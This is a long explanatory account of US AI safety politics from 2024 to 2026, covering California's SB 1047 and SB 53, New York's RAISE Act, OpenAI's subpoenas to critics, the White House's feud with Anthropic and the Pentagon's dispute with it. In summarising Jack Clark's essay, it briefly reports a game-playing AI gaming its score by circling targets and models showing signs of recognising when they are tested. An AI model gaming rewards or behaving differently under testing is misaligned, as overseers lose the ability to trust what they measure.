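The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version 49 to 15 on 28 August (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9 the next day (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Ghaffary (2024) reported an early Assembly count of 41 to 9, probably because members may add their votes later in the day. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia entry, gives slightly different totals of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the final Senate vote.

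Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill selected models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

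The first argument has some merit, because computing power only roughly indicates what a model can do. But it supports covering more models, and the industry had complained that the bill might cover too many. The second argument applies well to harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how a company uses an AI system. It applies less well to weapons, since a model that can help someone build one is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant.

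Newsom may also have had political reasons. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California, and Pelosi and a lobbyist close to him opposed the bill, though none of this proves that lobbying decided the matter. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, more than the bill had received.

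### SB 53: publish the plan and follow it

Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on what should replace the bill. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended that the state require openness from developers, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted Bengio's International AI Safety Report in 2025 on the problem lawmakers were weighing: rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly.

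Wiener built SB 53 largely on the group's advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All the developers it covers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failure to follow its own plan.

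SB 53 does not require audits, ban the release of dangerous models or create new liability for catastrophes. Its revenue threshold addresses the complaint about start-ups more clearly than SB 1047 did, but a new company with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue could train a very powerful model without having to publish a safety plan.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the final votes. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. The law gave the company much of what it had wanted in July 2024, including freedom to write its own plan and the 15-day deadline, but not the liability it had described as the core of its proposal. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. Under SB 53 a company can still adopt a weak plan,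 but it must follow the plan it publishes.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. Kwon later said the company had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments on making it consistent with other standards. However, Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, said OpenAI had asked Newsom to waive the requirements for any company doing safety evaluations with the federal government. OpenAI was already doing such evaluations, so the change would have exempted it. Meta called the bill a positive step after Newsom signed it.

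### Late changes to New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and Leading the Future later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. The text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

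Anthropic was less supportive of this bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June that it looked too broad and that large fines for technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. Bores rejected this criticism. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and the industry pressed her to veto or weaken it.

Hochul signed the bill in December, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. She signed on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments in its next session, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments removed the ban on release, replaced the computing-cost test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. OpenAI and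 Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, with agreed amendments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025, in force from January 2026 | Signed December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Any that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Any that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
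| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No, removed by the amendments |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

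The penalties in the two laws are very small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws' main effect will probably come from requiring companies to publish written promises, which employees, journalists and courts can use to judge the companies' conduct.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Calvin in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Encode was sponsoring SB 53, which the legislature had not yet passed. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He did not make most of the details public until October, after Newsom had signed the bill.

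OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its conversion to a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, a blogger hostile to OpenAI, reprinted the nine demands from a copy that Kwon had released. Several concerned whether Musk had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated its campaigns. OpenAI also asked about coordination with Meta, whose chief executive Musk had reportedly approached about a bid for OpenAI, and with the Future of Life Institute, the AI risk charity.

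Other demands were much broader. OpenAI asked for the identity of every Encode donor, the date and amount of each donation, and all documents about OpenAI's governance. It also requested "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was The Midas Project, a small watchdog run by Tyler Johnston in Oklahoma. OpenAI demanded the group's funding sources, including when and how much each donor gave, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said that, in practice, OpenAI was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation,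 a long-established charity with no particular focus on AI. The foundation's chief impact officer, Judith Bell, has criticised the large overlap between the boards of OpenAI's charity and company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

OpenAI said it was looking for hidden backers. According to The Decoder, its lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them". Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". He thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He said that lawyers habitually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

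Calvin answered that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode and had not been behind SB 53. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin described the affair as the most stressful time of his career. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if it had asked. His group, The Midas Project, had taken no part in the lawsuit. He also said that insurers had refused to cover the group after news of the dispute.

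OpenAI had some grounds to ask about Musk's money, because Encode had intervened in a lawsuit brought by a competitor and Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. Those facts do not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state bill that had nothing to do with the case. The Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out. But it arrived while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow OpenAI's restructuring, which the group opposed. The timing and breadth of the demands support the charge of intimidation but do not prove that OpenAI intended it.

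Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by commenting. He warned OpenAI against becoming a frightening power. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, suspected that almost none of its employees knew about the subpoenas. Helen Toner, the former director, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

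Little is publicly known about what the subpoenas produced. Encode formally objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. He also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the case. The period for collecting evidence had closed by mid-October, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk or a competitor funded Encode or The Midas Project.

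## The White House's charge that Anthropic and the safety lobby serve the left, 2025

While California and New York were writing their AI safety laws, much of the industry asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would suit it. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the wider safety lobby an old ally of the left. Yet Republicans had helped defeat the ban, and the state law that Anthropic endorsed put its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size.

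### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The idea appears to go back to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium". This account comes from *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the federal government to override state rules. OpenAI and Google also asked for a national framework, which OpenAI wanted to be voluntary.

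House Republicans offered nothing to replace the state laws. Congress has overridden state laws before, on trucking and food labels for example, but it put national rules in their place.

Republicans put the ban in Trump's budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Every provision in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money. A state that took any of it would have to suspend its AI laws or risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions qualify, allowed this, which surprised the ban's opponents.

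The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Most companies let trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce speak for them. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars, spent at least $1 million on advertisements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for the ban, and Sacks called it the "correct small government position". One technology lobbyist told Obsolete that Andreessen Horowitz had pushed for the ban more openly than the larger companies, which had feared looking greedy, but that "they all wanted it".

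AI safety groups lobbied against the ban on state AI laws. Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs, had worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, now the Senate Republican leader, and then spent two decades as a Senate aide. Americans for Responsible Innovation and two partners gathered 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument". But Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards were in place.

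Most of the opposition came from elsewhere. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Many opponents cared about children's safety, deepfakes or the rights of states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorised AI imitations of musicians. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would block more than 200 state laws, few of which concerned catastrophic risk.

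Blackburn at first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use this vague test to challenge almost any state law in court. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to remove the ban (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025)).

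Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against the amendment. The margin exaggerates the ban's unpopularity among senators, because its supporters had little reason to keep voting for it once it was clearly going to lose. Before the vote, at least four Republican senators had told Bloomberg they had reservations, enough to defeat the ban if every Democrat opposed it.

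Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

### Renewed attempts and the December order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump tried to put pressure on the states through lawsuits and federal money. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several agencies tasks:

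- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the $42.5 billion broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforced such laws.
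- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump also asked Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Those exemptions addressed some of the objections Republicans had raised that summer, but they did not apply to the lawsuits.

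The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said could force AI models to give false answers. But it also required the Commerce Department to list laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The laws in California and New York work mainly by requiring disclosure, so they were possible targets too.

Congress was still debating the question in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill for a three-year block on state laws about the development of AI models. A Democratic state senator from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio, with help from Americans for Responsible Innovation, organised a letter against the bill from 203 legislators in 42 states (Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed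 AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026)).

### Clark's essay and the White House's response

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are just clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

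Clark called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid". Anthropic's newest model had shown more signs of recognising what it was or when people were testing it, and AI was starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors. He recalled an experiment in which an AI system learned to drive a boat in a video game. It never finished the race, because it could score more points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets, even while the boat was on fire. Clark thought developers still had the same difficulty specifying what they wanted from a system.

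His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to workers, religious leaders and the public, and urged people to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and how their models behave. He expected a crisis that would give politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted transparency rules in place before it came. A reader who distrusted Anthropic could take that as a plan to use fear to get much stricter regulation.

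Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He offered to work with Sacks on a federal standard that would protect start-ups.

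A Bloomberg columnist then argued that the White House was targeting Anthropic for its principles. Sacks denied it and pointed out that the government had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for official use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quoted Sacks making a more partisan charge, that the company had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states.

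### Krishnan's claim about the left

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House AI adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz partner, extended the argument from Anthropic to the whole safety community. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) summarised his view that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. He accused the groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

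Krishnan also made a more careful criticism of how safety organisations do research. He thought they did good technical work but employed too few people who doubted their conclusions. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why Open Philanthropy and similar donors funded most of the people forecasting when powerful AI will arrive.

Some of his opponents accepted part of this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, agreed that forecasters had not always come from varied enough backgrounds and that the safety community had influenced the Biden administration. thezvi, a blogger on the safety side, defended Clark in *AI #138 Part 2*. He responded that few other donors were willing to pay for such forecasts, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan had urged safety groups to talk to.

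The charge that the safety lobby served the left had some basis, since the safety community had access to the Biden White House and Dustin Moskovitz gave money to Democrats. It fits the policy disputes less well. Pelosi had opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Republican national security hawks wanted many of the same limits on chip exports as the safety groups did, and Heritage and Blackburn sided with those groups in the dispute over the ten-year ban.

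In *The Devil You Know*, an essay urging both sides to compromise, Leicht argues that Sacks targeted safety advocates because they had no Republican senators of their own and so were politically safe to attack. Most of the industry's other critics are less friendly to technology, but Republican politicians take up their worries about jobs and children, so attacking those worries would have started a fight inside the party. This is Leicht's inference about motive, though it does explain why Sacks said little against Republicans who wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did.

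### Hoffman and Amodei answer Sacks

Anthropic's best-known defender was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, which made the partisan charge easier to repeat. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his investment firm, Greylock, held a stake in it. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk, whose AI company Hoffman had not praised, endorsed Sacks's reply.

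Amodei published a statement on 21 October meant to show how much Anthropic and the administration had in common. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and had hired people from both parties. Amodei quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt, and said this "perfectly captures our view". In response to the complaint about "woke" AI, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its main competitors.

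In the statement, Amodei played down some real disagreements with the administration. He argued against selling advanced chips to China and cited two Republican senators who agreed, but he did not say that the administration had allowed some of those sales. Anthropic had publicly criticised the administration in July for letting Nvidia export the H20 chip. Amodei also did not mention that he had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks therefore had reason to call Anthropic a critic of the administration, but that is a much weaker claim than that it worked for the left.

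### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In early November Sacks argued that wealthy donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media who had spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of think tanks, university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. The map traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By Weiss-Blatt's count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing AI risk, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded that this was not "a grassroots movement" but a "top down one".

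Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work promoted scientific and technological progress. It said AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders in both parties shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, said the movement was more fragmented than the map suggested. He added that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction, and that rich people's belief in a risk does not make it less serious.

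The $1 billion figure is plausible as a total over many years. AlgorithmWatch put Open Philanthropy's funding for research on AI safety and alignment at $336 million, and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute would add $665 million at its 2021 market value. But a large part of the total paid for technical research that few voters will read about, so the figure is weak evidence of propaganda.

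A funding map can show that seemingly independent organisations share a donor, and that many of them might close without that donor. This helps a journalist or senator who hears the same advice from five think tanks. The map can't show that the organisations coordinate, or that their message changed the mind of anyone outside politics. To show that the money changed public opinion, Sacks would have needed evidence that people became more worried after seeing the groups' campaigns, or that their worries matched what the donors were paying to publicise.

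The available evidence suggests otherwise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's main worries, and describes a safety community long hesitant to campaign on such everyday concerns. The comparison with China is also weak, because the two countries differ in media, politics and recent economic growth. Canadians and the Dutch were about as sceptical as Americans in the Ipsos survey that produced the figures, so lobbying in the United States is unlikely to be the main explanation.

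The donors do want to change public opinion, and safety groups later tried harder to do so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some groups were recruiting online content creators to warn about AI. But by then, surveys already showed that most Americans favoured government rules. Supporters of the ten-year ban also had some funders in common, since Meta had paid for American Edge and Google for part of R Street's work.

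### Would Anthropic profit from the rules it supports?

Large companies can afford the fixed costs of regulation more easily than start-ups, so whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on which companies must comply.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his statement, so it had to comply along with OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which could easily afford to. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. He overstated the exemption when he said it covered every company below the threshold. A smaller developer that trains a very large model still has some duties, though few start-ups can afford to train one.

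Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the wave of state laws. Anthropic had started neither SB 1047, which it had asked California to weaken, nor the RAISE Act, which it had criticised as too broad. According to thezvi, SB 53 was the only state bill Anthropic had clearly endorsed, and Sacks had praised that bill a week earlier as a possible model for a national law.

The strongest argument for Sacks's view rests on more than SB 53. Anthropic already wrote safety plans and tested its models for dangerous abilities, so a law requiring both would add little to its work. People who fear AI may also prefer to buy from the company best known for caution. Limits on chip exports hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. If transparency rules led to a requirement for government approval, the largest labs could wait for it more easily than start-ups. Developers of open models might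 be unable to get approval at all, because they lose control of a model once they publish it.

Sacks made this last argument most clearly in August 2026, after he had left his White House post. He warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that issue driving licences, would make companies queue for approval and would help China. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also disagreed with Amodei about power, saying that Amodei considered advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

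Sacks was responding to a post in which Amodei had defended Anthropic against criticism from Gavin Baker, an investor. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of those rules exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or covered only the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tended to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. He said he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models".

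Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains find it easier to comply. The example is good evidence against the claim that regulation must destroy competition, but it is less relevant to Sacks's worry about delays, because restaurants do not need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

Anthropic's position has also hurt the company. It says that it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. It also angered the administration that would shape any national law, which a company mainly seeking rules written by friendly officials would have had reason to avoid. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, which forced the company to disable it for all users for two weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government*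 (2026) linked Anthropic's troubles in Washington to Amodei's failure to court Trump as other technology executives had. The controls may have had other causes, since OpenAI was also holding back the wide release of a new model that month at the government's request.

These costs make a purely commercial motive less likely, but they don't rule one out, because a commercial strategy can fail, and a reputation for safety also attracts staff and customers. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere but called the company hypocritical, saying its example made it acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

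Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition treated believers and profiteers as separate groups, but a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it. The charge of regulatory capture fails for SB 53, though, because the law spares nearly all the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. The charge would be a more serious objection to a licensing system, which Anthropic was not asking for in 2025.

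### Amodei goes to Washington

On 4 December 2025, Amodei met Trump administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators to repair relations. A spokesperson said they discussed AI policy, export controls and the need for "America and its democratic allies" to win the AI race (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). The company called the talks "productive and substantive".

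Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, met Trump and Republican lawmakers in Washington the same week and told reporters that restrictions on chip sales had not slowed China's progress. The administration had already agreed to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. A week after Amodei's visit, Trump signed the order against state AI laws.

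## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using laws meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, but technology trade associations and employees of rival labs supported it in court. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about the designation, and the case was still open in late November.

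### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms to let them use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its ban on the two disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

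In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. Dario Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. One meeting took place on 4 December, when Amodei was also in Washington to repair relations with the administration. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

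Amodei supported the limit on surveillance because he thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the two posts

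Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Its refusal covered "a narrow set of cases".

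Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he also called "defective altruism". He said Anthropic's true aim was a veto over military operations, and he promised "a better and more patriotic service". He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

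This was a harsher version of the charge David Sacks had made the previous autumn. Anthropic replied without arguing about ideology, calling the designation "legally unsound" and saying that no punishment would change its position on "mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons".

Amodei was less careful in a memo to staff, which The Information obtained. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it supported AI regulation, had kept its red lines and had not supported Trump. The company had announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action two weeks before the memo. But on 4 March, after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon would have had little reason to keep negotiating if the company's politics had been the main obstacle.

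### The legal basis

Hegseth based the supply-chain risk designation on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if there is a risk that an adversary may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into, or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must also conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, was part of a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

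The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

Michael had made the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

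### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders need to know their tools will work when they need them. He also argued that elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that nobody elected Anthropic. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said that an AI supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

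As an example, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at the December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If Anthropic proposed that, it was asking for a role that no military could sensibly give a supplier during combat.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (WFMD). This makes Anthropic's clauses look unnecessary, but it also means that accepting them would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice.

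The government's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but a poor reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur. Section 3252 is aimed at suppliers who secretly tamper with systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had also considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which he would hardly have done if he thought the model was unsafe.

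### How the industry divided

Anthropic's competitors were willing to take its place. Google and OpenAI already supplied GenAI.mil, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In his memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it "straight up lies". OpenAI had just won business from his company, so his memo is weak evidence of the deal's terms.

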